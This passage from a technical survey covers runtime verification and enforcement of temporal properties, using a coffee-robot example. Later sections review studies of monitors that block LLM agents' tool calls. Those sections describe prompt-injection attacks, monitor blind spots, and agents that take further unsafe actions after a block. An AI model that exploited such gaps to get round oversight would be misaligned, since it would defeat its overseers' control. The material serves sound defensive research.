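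*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows how to monitor, as fully as possible, a property that is not BLS-monitorable. It approximates the property with the smallest safety property that contains it, which has exactly the same bad prefixes, and the largest guarantee property inside it, which has exactly the same good prefixes. Monitoring both approximations therefore loses no verdicts. The original property can no longer be refuted once the safety approximation is certain to hold, and it can no longer be confirmed once the guarantee approximation is certain to fail. When both have happened, no further verdict is possible and the monitor can stop.

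For X request(Sue) ∨ G F *empty*, the monitor stops after the first action, with or without a verdict. Stopping early saves resources when a system runs a separate monitor for every user or every file. For the response property, the safety approximation permits every run and the guarantee approximation permits none, so the monitor stops without a verdict before the first action. To get a verdict without a model, the specifier has to change the commitment, for example by adding a deadline.

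### Monitors for language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 apply temporal monitors to agents that use a language model to choose *tool calls*, such as sending an email or transferring money. These agents are hard to model in advance, but their tool calls are easy to record.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, fed recorded runs from existing benchmarks to MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic with variables and time limits. They did not run any agents themselves. Their five basic rules are all safety properties that require an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something or making a payment.

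The STAC benchmark contains 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually. The rules flagged 347 of them (71.8%). Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the text an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In just over half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call.

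These figures provide little evidence about temporal logic, as Kekatos and colleagues point out. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the exception "unless there was an approval" never applied, and the monitor flagged every risky action, as a list of keywords would have. In the banking tasks, where both the attacks and the legitimate work involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

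A rule that really used the history did better. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging all unapproved transfers, this reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the rule removed the alarm from 75 of 700 such runs. This kind of monitor needs a trustworthy record of the past, but that record may include text written by an attacker.

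The recordings could not be used to test most of what temporal logic is for. None of the three attack and safety benchmarks records when anything happened, so rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could only be tried on invented logs. Approvals were almost absent. Better recording would not fix this for AgentDojo, because each run contains only one message from the user, who never has a chance to approve what the agent proposes. In τ-bench, where customers talk with the agent throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain permission from the user before a change to the database. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to test whether a monitor would detect them.

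Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a monitor called ContrAgent, developed from software by a company that employs two of them. Each specification pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, both written as LTLf formulas, which the monitor checks by formula progression. It can examine recorded runs or block a call before the agent makes it. On customer-service tasks with written procedures, blocking raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 32% to 98% and lowered the share of permitted tasks it completed from 91% to 90%. With the procedures in its instructions, the agent handled 94% of forbidden requests correctly and completed 64% of permitted tasks.

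On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. It identified legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have.

Both studies also used R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Kekatos and colleagues used five general rules, which detected 23.6% of the unsafe records. They attributed this to harms that lie in the content of a text and do not show in the pattern of calls. ContrAgent's result suggests that this limit depends heavily on the basic propositions. The five rules look only at the type of action, whereas ContrAgent's propositions can match patterns in text. ContrAgent's rules also came from the benchmark's own list of risks.

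A count of violations can depend just as heavily on a single rule. Xiao and colleagues examined 4,464 runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and measured how often an agent completes a task in all four of its attempts. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, did so for 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. When they also required it to follow every procedural rule, the figure was 0% in all three domains. Nearly all the successful runs had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When they excluded that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%.

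In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. All nine scripted attacks in each setting succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it. It refused no action in the nine harmless scripts. The monitor borrows the four verdicts of RV-LTL but uses "presumably" differently, to mean that the judgement rests on a rough test such as a list of suspicious words. All the rules concern the past or the present, so no verdict changes as the run goes on, and the monitor cannot express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgical facility.

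ContrAgent can express such requirements because its agents work in sessions that end. If the agent owes a customer a confirmation, that obligation stays open during the session. At the end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligations, and those it then leaves unmet count as violations. For an agent like the coffee robot, whose session never ends, an obligation could stay open forever without counting as a violation.

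## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline, a rate or a discount

A log can never prove that the robot has violated the requirement to serve Sue eventually, because she might still get her turn after the log ends. Detecting violations therefore takes a different requirement. The usual replacements are a deadline, a limit on the average wait, and a score in which later events count for less. None of them is satisfied by exactly the same runs as the response property.

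### The coffee robot's deadline

Let F≤d φ mean that φ holds now or after at most d more actions. For a fixed d this is ordinary LTL. For example, F≤2 φ is φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ. The response property with a deadline is

G(request(Sue) → F≤d select(Sue)).

Like any requirement with a fixed deadline, this is a safety property. If Sue asks at position i and the robot misses the deadline, the prefix ending at position i + d is enough to prove the violation.

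In the model of Claßen and Lakemeyer, with k places in the queue, the shortest deadline that the robot always meets is 4k − 1 actions. Sue waits longest if the robot has just selected someone else's request and she then takes the last free place, with k − 1 requests ahead of hers. The following actions can happen up to and including her selection:

- 2 actions to finish the current round, a pickup and a delivery
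- 3(k − 1) actions to serve the people ahead of her
- 1 action to select her request
- k − 1 new requests, because the queue is full when she joins it and each of the k − 1 selections before hers frees one place

The total is 2 + 3(k − 1) + 1 + (k − 1) = 4k − 1.

No other starting point gives a longer wait. Let a again be the number of requests ahead of Sue's, c the number of actions left in the robot's current round, and f the number of free places. The measure 4a + c + f falls by exactly one with every action until the robot selects her request. When she joins the queue, a + f = k − 1 and c is at most 2, so the measure is at most 4k − 2, and at most that many actions can come before the robot selects her request. With 100 places, she gets her turn by the 399th action. The earlier measure, 6a + 2c + f, only gave a limit of 598.

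For k = 2, the deadline is 7, which we can check by hand. Ann asks for coffee and the robot selects her request. Bill asks next, then Sue, which fills the queue.

| Actions since Sue asked | Latest action | Queue | 4a + c + f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | requestCoffee(Sue) | Bill, Sue | 6 |
| 1 | pickupCoffee | Bill, Sue | 5 |
| 2 | bringCoffee(Ann) | Bill, Sue | 4 |
| 3 | selectRequest(Bill) | Sue | 3 |
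| 4 | requestCoffee(Carl) | Sue, Carl | 2 |
| 5 | pickupCoffee | Sue, Carl | 1 |
| 6 | bringCoffee(Bill) | Sue, Carl | 0 |
| 7 | selectRequest(Sue) | Carl | – |

A deadline of 6 would therefore be too short. A robot that always serves the newest request can miss even the deadline of 7:

requestCoffee(Sue), requestCoffee(Bill), selectRequest(Bill), pickupCoffee, requestCoffee(Bill), bringCoffee(Bill), selectRequest(Bill), pickupCoffee.

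Seven actions have followed Sue's request without a selection for her, so a monitor can report a violation at the last pickup.

Every run that meets the deadline also satisfies the response property, but a run can satisfy the response property and miss the deadline. Suppose the queue has no limit, seven colleagues make requests right after Sue, and the robot then selects hers. Each request counts as an action, so she gets her turn with the eighth action, which is one too late. For any deadline d, d requests right after hers have the same effect.

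### A limit that nobody has to name

A specifier may want to promise that Sue's wait has a limit without knowing what the limit is, for example because nobody has decided how long the queue will be. Prompt-LTL adds an operator F_P, "promptly", for this. *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines F_P φ to hold at a position if φ holds within the next b steps, where all the prompt operators in the formula share the same b. A robot satisfies G(request(Sue) → F_P select(Sue)) if one value of b works for all its runs.

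If a robot has finitely many states and satisfies the ordinary response property without any fairness assumption, it also satisfies the prompt version. Otherwise, Sue could wait for more steps than the robot has states. The robot would then revisit a state during her wait and could repeat that cycle forever, violating the ordinary property.

This argument fails under fairness assumptions. Suppose the robot may choose any waiting request and we assume strong fairness toward Sue's selection. Sue gets her turn on every fair run, but the robot can serve Bill any finite number of times first, so no b works for all runs. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) makes the same point about processes that share a scheduler. If the scheduler can delay a process without limit, no non-trivial Prompt-LTL specification holds, so the paper considers only schedulers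 with bounded delays.

Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger had proposed such an assumption, *finitary fairness*, in the 1990s. The finitary version of weak fairness requires each run to have some bound on how many times in a row the scheduler passes over an enabled task. The bound may differ between runs, and nobody has to know it. This excludes a scheduler that makes the robot wait for one action, then two, then three, and so on. Alur and Henzinger argued that the exclusion matters little in practice, because any fair scheduler with finitely many states already satisfies the stronger assumption.

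Even so, bounding the scheduler's delays doesn't always bound Sue's wait. Suppose the queue is unlimited and the office and the robot take strict turns. The robot is never passed over more than once in a row, but it needs three actions to serve one person, and three new requests arrive in that time. The queue keeps growing, and each newcomer waits longer than the one before. Everyone is eventually served, so this run satisfies the response property, but the waits grow without limit.

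A promise that a limit exists, without saying what it is, also lacks the main advantage of a deadline. However long Sue has waited, the limit might be longer, so no log can show that the promise was broken.

No Büchi automaton can recognise the runs on which Sue's waits are bounded. If one could, another could recognise the runs on which she always gets an answer but her waits are unbounded, such as waits of 1, 2, 3 and so on. But a Büchi automaton that accepts any run accepts one that ends in a repeated cycle. If Sue always gets an answer on such a run, her waits are bounded, so the second automaton cannot exist.

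Synthesis is still possible, with computational complexity similar to that of LTL synthesis. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) gives an algorithm that approximates the smallest b that an agent can guarantee.

### Deadlines in seconds

Seven actions might take a minute or a day. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, puts time limits on the temporal operators. G(request(Sue) → F≤300 select(Sue)) means that Sue gets her turn within 300 seconds of each request. The formula describes timed runs, which record when each action happens.

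An agent can miss either kind of deadline while meeting the other. Eight quick requests can take it past the seven-action deadline within a few seconds, and a jammed coffee machine can take it past the 300-second deadline during a single pickup.

A deadline in seconds is a safety property only if time keeps advancing. Suppose Sue asks for a turn at time 0, and the model allows the next actions to happen at 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of a second, and so on. She might never get her turn, but no prefix reaches the 300-second deadline, so no prefix shows that it was missed. A monitor also needs its own clock. If it only receives the robot's actions and the robot freezes, it can't detect that the deadline has passed.

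In *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints*, Hofmann and Schupp (2022) use MTL to state hardware constraints like those in Hofmann's thesis, such as having the camera on for long enough before grasping an object. Their controller must meet these constraints and ensure that the program eventually finishes.

Their method works only on finite executions, because MTL is undecidable over infinite ones, so it doesn't apply to the coffee robot's endless loop. A developer could apply it to a program that runs for one working day and stops in the evening. But the robot could then meet every constraint on Monday and ignore Sue from Tuesday on.

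### Averages

A specification can also give each run a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the classical definitions to such *quantitative properties*. A quantitative property is *safe* if, whenever a claim of the form "the value is at least v" is false for a run, some prefix of that run refutes it. It is *co-safe* if the same holds for claims of the form "the value is at most v".

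Take the number of actions between a request and its selection as the wait:

- The shortest wait on a run is safe. Once somebody gets a turn after 3 actions, the shortest wait can't be 4 or more.
- The longest wait is co-safe. Once somebody has waited 8 actions, the longest wait can't be 7 or less. The claim "the longest wait is at most 7" is the robot's deadline.
- The long-run average wait is neither. If the waits alternate between 3 and 7 forever, the average is 5, and a thousand slow deliveries at the start wouldn't change it. After any log, the average can still turn out to be very low or infinite.

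A low average is compatible with neglecting someone forever. Suppose Sue asks once, and then the robot repeats this round with Bill:

requestCoffee(Bill), selectRequest(Bill), pickupCoffee, bringCoffee(Bill).

After n rounds, Bill has waited one action for each of his n requests, and Sue has waited 4n actions for her single request. The average wait per request is (n + 4n)/(n + 1), which approaches 5. The run therefore satisfies "the average wait is at most 7", although Sue never gets a turn.

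A run can also satisfy the response property and have an infinite average wait, as Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*. If successive waits are 1, 2, 3 and so on, every request gets an answer, but the average of the first n waits is (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit.

### Discounts

A discount makes later events count for less. In one example, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç give a run the value 1 if it never violates a given safety rule, and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if the violation becomes certain with the nth action. If the rule forbids picking up a second cup, a robot that first breaks it with its third action scores 0.875, and one that first breaks it with its tenth scores about 0.99902.

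A monitor can determine a discounted value to any desired precision by observing enough actions. After ten actions without a violation, the final value must lie between 0.99902 and 1, whatever the robot does next. Discounting properties are both safe and co-safe, and Boker and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the set of values, they are the only properties that are both.

The drawback of discounting is that late violations hardly affect the score. Someone who requires a score of at least 0.999 accepts a robot that follows the rule for nine actions and then picks up a second cup at every opportunity.

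Discounting can reverse the ranking of strategies for a goal that the robot should reach eventually. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, describe the usual scheme, in which a run that first reaches its goal at step j earns γʲ for some γ below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can take one of two routes to the coffee machine. The long route always gets it there at step 20. The short one gets it there at step 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise the robot falls down the stairs and never arrives. The long route earns 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and the short one earns 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, so discounting favours the short route even though the long one is certain to reach the machine.

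With γ = 0.92, the long route again has the higher discounted value. But how close γ must be to 1 depends on probabilities the designer may not know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) also note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most learning algorithms for discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Splitting a score into a deadline and an average

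Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç prove that every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe property and a live one. A quantitative property is *live* if, for every run whose value is below the maximum, there is some v for which the claim "the value is at least v" is false but no finite prefix of the run refutes it. If the only values are 0 and 1, taking the minimum is the same as intersecting two sets of runs, and the theorem reduces to Alpern and Schneider's.

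The safe part gives each run the highest value that its prefixes still allow. The live part equals the original value wherever that is lower than the safe part, and the maximum value everywhere else.

In an example adapted from theirs, a run scores 0 if any wait exceeds 7 actions, and otherwise 7 minus its long-run average wait. The shortest possible wait is one action, so the best score is 6. We also give a score of 6 to a run without requests.

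| Waits on the run | Score | Safe part | Live part |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| alternately 3 and 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| one wait of 8, all others 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The value of the safe part depends only on whether the robot has kept the deadline, and a monitor can detect when that value drops from 6 to 0. The value of the live part depends on the average and not on the deadline. A developer can therefore monitor the safe part but needs another argument, such as a proof about the robot's program, for the live part.

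*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) presents a tool that carries out this split for *quantitative automata*, which are finite machines with a number on each transition. Long-run averages are harder to handle, because no algorithm can always decide whether two automata that use them give the same value on every run. An algorithm can still decide whether one of these automata is safe, by reducing the question to whether a certain automaton gives all runs a single value.

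### What a finite number of trials can teach

A robot sometimes has to learn a strategy by trial and error because nobody knows how likely its actions are to succeed. The standard guarantee for this is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a number of trials that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, the learned strategy must be within ε of the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

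Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula.

The argument uses two environments that look alike. Suppose a coffee machine has two unlabelled buttons. Each press of the good button makes coffee with probability p, and each press of the bad button permanently breaks the machine with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is F *coffee*, and the robot may restart with a working machine at any time during training.

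1. Until a press has some effect, the robot can't tell this machine from one with the buttons swapped. The probability that N presses have any effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.
2. For any strategy, the probabilities of getting coffee from the two machines add up to 1. The best strategy for each machine succeeds with probability 1, so no strategy can be close to the best on both.
3. The robot therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p = 0.01 and 1,609 if p = 0.001.

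Since p can be as small as we like, no number of presses is enough for every machine. Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. They show that for each one, some repeating behaviour satisfies the formula if it continues forever but violates it if the run leaves that behaviour in a certain way, however late, or the reverse. For the response property, the robot can wait forever while nobody asks, which satisfies the formula. But after any number of waits, Sue might ask and never get a turn, which violates it.

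They also tested several existing learning algorithms, which needed more and more samples as p fell.

This result still applies when the formula includes a deadline. G(request(Sue) → F≤7 select(Sue)) is a safety property, but the robot may first violate it after a million actions, so no fixed H is enough to decide whether the robot satisfies it. To make the formula finitary, the specifier also has to limit the period it covers, for example to requests within the first 1,000 actions. A robot that serves everyone promptly during that period and then stops working satisfies the new formula, but violates the response property if Sue asks again.

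Discounted scores do allow PAC learning, because everything after a long enough prefix changes the score by less than ε. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends this result to other objectives whose value can be determined to any desired accuracy from a long enough prefix. It also reviews methods that replace an LTL formula with a relaxed version that has adjustable parameters, and train on that. The best strategy for the relaxed version becomes optimal for the original formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

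### Learning with extra knowledge

The impossibility result assumes that the learner knows nothing about p. If the robot knows that p is at least 0.01, then at least one of 459 presses will have an effect with probability at least 99%, and a single effect reveals which button is which.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) turns this idea into a general algorithm. The algorithm must be given the *recurrence time* T, which is long enough that, under any fixed strategy, a trial of T steps has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state in some group twice. The group must be one that the agent moves around in forever once it enters, so such a trial shows what the agent will keep doing. To encourage exploration, the algorithm treats any rarely tried action as leading to success. The number of samples it needs is polynomial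 in T and the other parameters.

If T is unknown but the smallest positive transition probability p_min is known, Perez and colleagues give an upper limit for it. With S states,

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minˢ).

For nine states and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 27,600 steps if p_min = 0.5, but about 54 billion if p_min = 0.1. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it may be of little practical use in the second.

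Palasamudram and colleagues guess p_min instead of requiring it as an input. Their algorithm handles goals of the form "reach one of these states" and works in stages. In stage n, it assumes that p_min is at least 2⁻ⁿ and learns with tolerance and failure probability both set to 2⁻ⁿ.

If the true p_min is 0.01, the guess is correct from stage 7 on. Later the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best strategy and the next best, so any successful stage must produce an optimal strategy. The failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every strategy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal. This is a persistence property, F G *optimal*, and the learner can't determine from its finite experience whether it has reached that stage.

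These methods restart the agent during training, which isn't possible for an agent that must run without interruption. Kazemi and colleagues avoid restarts by converting the specification into a long-run average reward. They assume that the specification is absolutely live and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Under these assumptions, their algorithm converges to an optimal strategy.

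The response property isn't absolutely live, but putting F in front makes it so. The resulting formula, F G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)), is equivalent to the reactivity property G F request(Sue) → G F select(Sue). If Sue asks once, is never selected and never asks again, the run satisfies this formula but violates the original.

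## Stopping or correcting an agent at run time

When a monitor reports that the robot has picked up a second cup, it is too late to prevent the violation. To prevent it, a program must see each action before the robot performs it and be able to intervene. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three roles for a monitor. In runtime verification, the monitor only observes and reports. In runtime adaptation, it reacts after a violation, for example to limit the damage. In runtime enforcement, it sits between the system and the outside world and changes the actions that pass through it, so that the violation never happens.

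Enforcement has two standard requirements. A mechanism is *sound* if all the behaviour it allows satisfies the property, and *transparent* if it leaves behaviour that already satisfies the property essentially unchanged. A mechanism that blocks every action is sound for the rule about the second cup, but it isn't transparent.

### Mechanisms that can only halt the agent

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch an agent's steps and can do nothing except terminate it. Here, executions can be finite as well as infinite, because a halted agent leaves a finite one. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties:

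1. The mechanism sees a single execution, so it can only enforce a requirement on single executions. This excludes non-interference, for example.
2. It can't see the future. If an execution would be unacceptable should it end now, the mechanism has to prevent it, even if some continuation would make it acceptable, because the agent might stop at that point. Every continuation of an unacceptable finite execution must therefore be unacceptable too.
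3. It must reject an unacceptable execution after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions amount to the definition of safety. The response property fails the second condition because an execution that ends just after Sue's request is unacceptable, but the robot could still make it acceptable by selecting her request.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the agent. Halting the robot can't enforce "Sue gets her turn within 300 seconds", because the clock keeps running. Schneider points out that a limit on execution steps is enforceable, since a halted agent takes no more steps. In the coffee example, however, new requests also count as actions, and people can still make them after the robot halts, so the mechanism would have to close the queue too.

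Halting an agent can break a liveness commitment. Suppose a faulty robot is about to pick up a second cup while Bill is waiting. If the mechanism halts it, the robot never breaks the rule about cups, but Bill never gets his turn. If left running, the robot might have broken the rule and still served him. In a similar example from Schneider, a seller who has received payment may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can obey this rule by taking the money and stopping.

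A program with one task loses at most that task when it halts, but an agent that is supposed to run forever also fails everyone who would have made a request later. Restarting the agent can help, but the liveness proof then has to cover restarts, including what happens to the requests that were in the queue.

### Delaying, suppressing and inserting actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that more powerful mechanisms can enforce more than safety properties. It models these mechanisms as *edit automata*, which can have infinitely many states. An edit automaton reads the next action the agent attempts. It can *suppress* that action, so that it has no outside effect, or *insert* an action of its own while the agent's action is pending. To let an action through, it inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt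 the agent, it suppresses everything from then on.

Such an automaton can delay actions until it knows that they are acceptable:

1. It suppresses the agent's actions but remembers them, while the agent continues as if they had taken effect.
2. Whenever the whole sequence so far is acceptable, it releases all the actions it has held back.

This works for every *renewal property*, meaning a property that an infinite run satisfies if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes do. If the run satisfies the property, the automaton eventually releases every action. Otherwise, it releases only the actions up to the end of the last prefix that satisfies the property.

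Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of an acceptable run are acceptable and an unacceptable run has only finitely many acceptable prefixes. The response property for Sue alone is also a renewal property if we count a finite run as acceptable when she has no request pending at the end.

Ligatti and colleagues also determined the exact class, requiring the mechanism to leave acceptable executions completely unchanged. An edit automaton can enforce a property if and only if the empty execution satisfies it and an infinite run σ satisfies it exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

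- Infinitely many prefixes of σ satisfy the property.
- σ satisfies the property, and after some prefix it is the only acceptable continuation left, which the automaton can compute from that prefix.

In the second case, the automaton can ignore the agent and produce the rest of the run itself. Ligatti and colleagues think this adds little in practice. They assume throughout that an algorithm can decide whether an execution satisfies the property. Under this assumption, a mechanism that can only halt the agent can enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty execution satisfies.

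| Commitment | Halting only | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never picks up a second cup | yes | yes |
| If the robot does anything, it eventually writes a log entry | no | yes |
| Every request from Sue leads to a turn | no | yes |
| Every request from Sue or Bill leads to a turn | no | no |
| The robot never stops | no | no |

The table assumes that the mechanism can hold back any action, including a request. It cannot enforce the promise to both Sue and Bill because their requests can overlap forever. Suppose both ask, Sue gets her turn and asks again, then Bill gets his and asks again, and so on. Each request is eventually granted, but one of them is always waiting, so no prefix after the first request is acceptable. An automaton that waited for an acceptable prefix would hold back this run forever, even though the whole run satisfies the promise. Ligatti and colleagues give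 the same example with two resources that a program must eventually release after acquiring them.

The positive answer for Sue alone is also less useful than it looks. If the robot neglects her forever, the automaton never releases her request, so the visible execution contains no unanswered request and satisfies the property even though Sue gets no coffee. In a real office, the automaton couldn't suppress her request, because she has already made it.

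Holding back the robot's own actions can fail too. To enforce "every pickup leads to a delivery", the automaton would have to delay the pickup until the robot delivers the cup, but the robot can't deliver the cup without first picking it up. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor likewise can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. The method suits database transactions, where a program can prepare a group of changes before anyone else sees them.

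An automaton could also insert selectRequest(Sue) once Sue has waited too long, but this would change some acceptable runs, because the robot might have selected her later without help. To correct the robot in time, the specifier has to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

### Shields

Schneider also considered requiring a mechanism to let the agent try another step instead of halting it. Such a mechanism can enforce fewer properties, because the agent may already be in a state where every available step violates the property. A *shield*, a component synthesized from a safety property and a model of the agent's options and its environment, avoids such states by intervening earlier. The synthesis solves the safety game described earlier, which gives the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows any action that keeps the agent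 in this set and replaces any other action with one that does.

Suppose the queue has two places, the robot always proposes to serve the newest request, and Sue must get her turn within seven actions. Sue asks, and Bill asks just after her.

1. The robot proposes selectRequest(Bill), with six of the seven actions left. If it serves Bill first, Sue's selection comes at most five actions from now: Bill's selection, one new request, a pickup, a delivery and Sue's selection. The shield lets the action through.
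2. The robot selects Bill's request and picks up his coffee, Bill asks again, and the robot delivers his cup. It proposes selectRequest(Bill) again, but only two actions are left. The shield replaces the proposal with selectRequest(Sue).

A mechanism that waited until the last moment would have allowed selecting Bill a second time, because that wouldn't itself have missed the deadline. The robot would then have had to pick up coffee when only selecting Sue could meet the deadline.

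The shield isn't transparent. With four actions left, it would stop the robot from serving Bill first, even though the robot would still be in time if nobody else asked. The shield also depends on its model, so if a pickup can fail and the model leaves this out, five actions may not be enough.

### Enforcement for language-model agents

The robot's program is short enough to model, but an agent built on a language model is much harder to predict. Systems for such agents therefore usually intercept each tool call and check it against the calls so far. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system, Agent-C, on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. A typical rule requires the agent to identify a customer before looking up that customer's order. When the model proposes a call, an automatic solver checks whether the sequence of calls,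 including the new one, could still be completed in a way that satisfies all the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C blocks a call if it would create a hopeless prefix. Its language also includes rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". But an open file doesn't block other calls, because the agent could still close it later. Agent-C checks for unmet obligations only when the agent tries to finish, and if it finds any, it marks the session as ending in error. Its logic assumes that every session ends, so an agent that ran forever could leave the file open forever.

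Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with no protection and with two other systems. AgentSpec checks rules when particular actions come up, and DynaGuard uses a language model to judge whether the agent follows a written policy. These are the results for retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights:

| System | Tasks without a rule violation | Tasks completed without a violation | Harmful requests carried out |
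|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The last column comes from a separate set of 17 tasks in which the user asks for something forbidden. The 100% follows from the design of Agent-C, which enforces the same policy that the test checks. The second column is more informative, because a system could avoid all violations by doing nothing. The improvement was smaller for stronger models. On the ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised completion without violations from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did better than Agent-C, at 38.7% to 35.8%. Averaged over retail and airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 seconds without protection.

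*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that use *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that often come from other companies. A language model translates a skill's written rules into a formal policy, and a solver checks the agent's calls against it. The rules can track a particular object across several calls. For example, a driving system may have to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it, and validating some other file doesn't count, even if each call looks correct on its own. VIGIL can block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step. Like Agent-C, it judges obligations that depend on a later step only when the run ends, so it can prevent only violations of safety properties.

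Li and colleagues tested how well VIGIL recognises violations in 152 recorded runs, of which 72 contained one and 80 didn't:

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which grants permissions for individual calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation. In another 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. Those runs recorded commands to outside programs instead of executing them, so they measure how well VIGIL detects violations but not whether agents finish their work after it blocks a call.

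Some of the false alarms came from errors in translating the rules into formal versions, not from the solver. One rule applied only to bulk changes in a calendar, but its formal version applied to every change, so the solver enforced it on single changes too.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found that runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study on τ-bench, safeguards intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. After a safeguard blocked one action, agents often went on to take other unsafe actions.

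Agent-C's results on the same benchmark look very different. Dantas and colleagues think this is because Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues tested, also blocked calls on customer-service tasks, but it hardly reduced the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed. Blocking therefore doesn't always reduce task completion so much.

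Dantas and colleagues have little confidence in most of the figures they review. They rated the evidence with GRADE, a standard scale for the certainty of research findings. They gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They rated the other two "Moderate". The 94% finding rests on a single study. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

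The review defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and counts the tasks that an agent completes safely and correctly. The coffee robot never completes its task, so this measure doesn't apply to it directly. A developer could count each request as a separate task, but would then have to give each one a deadline.
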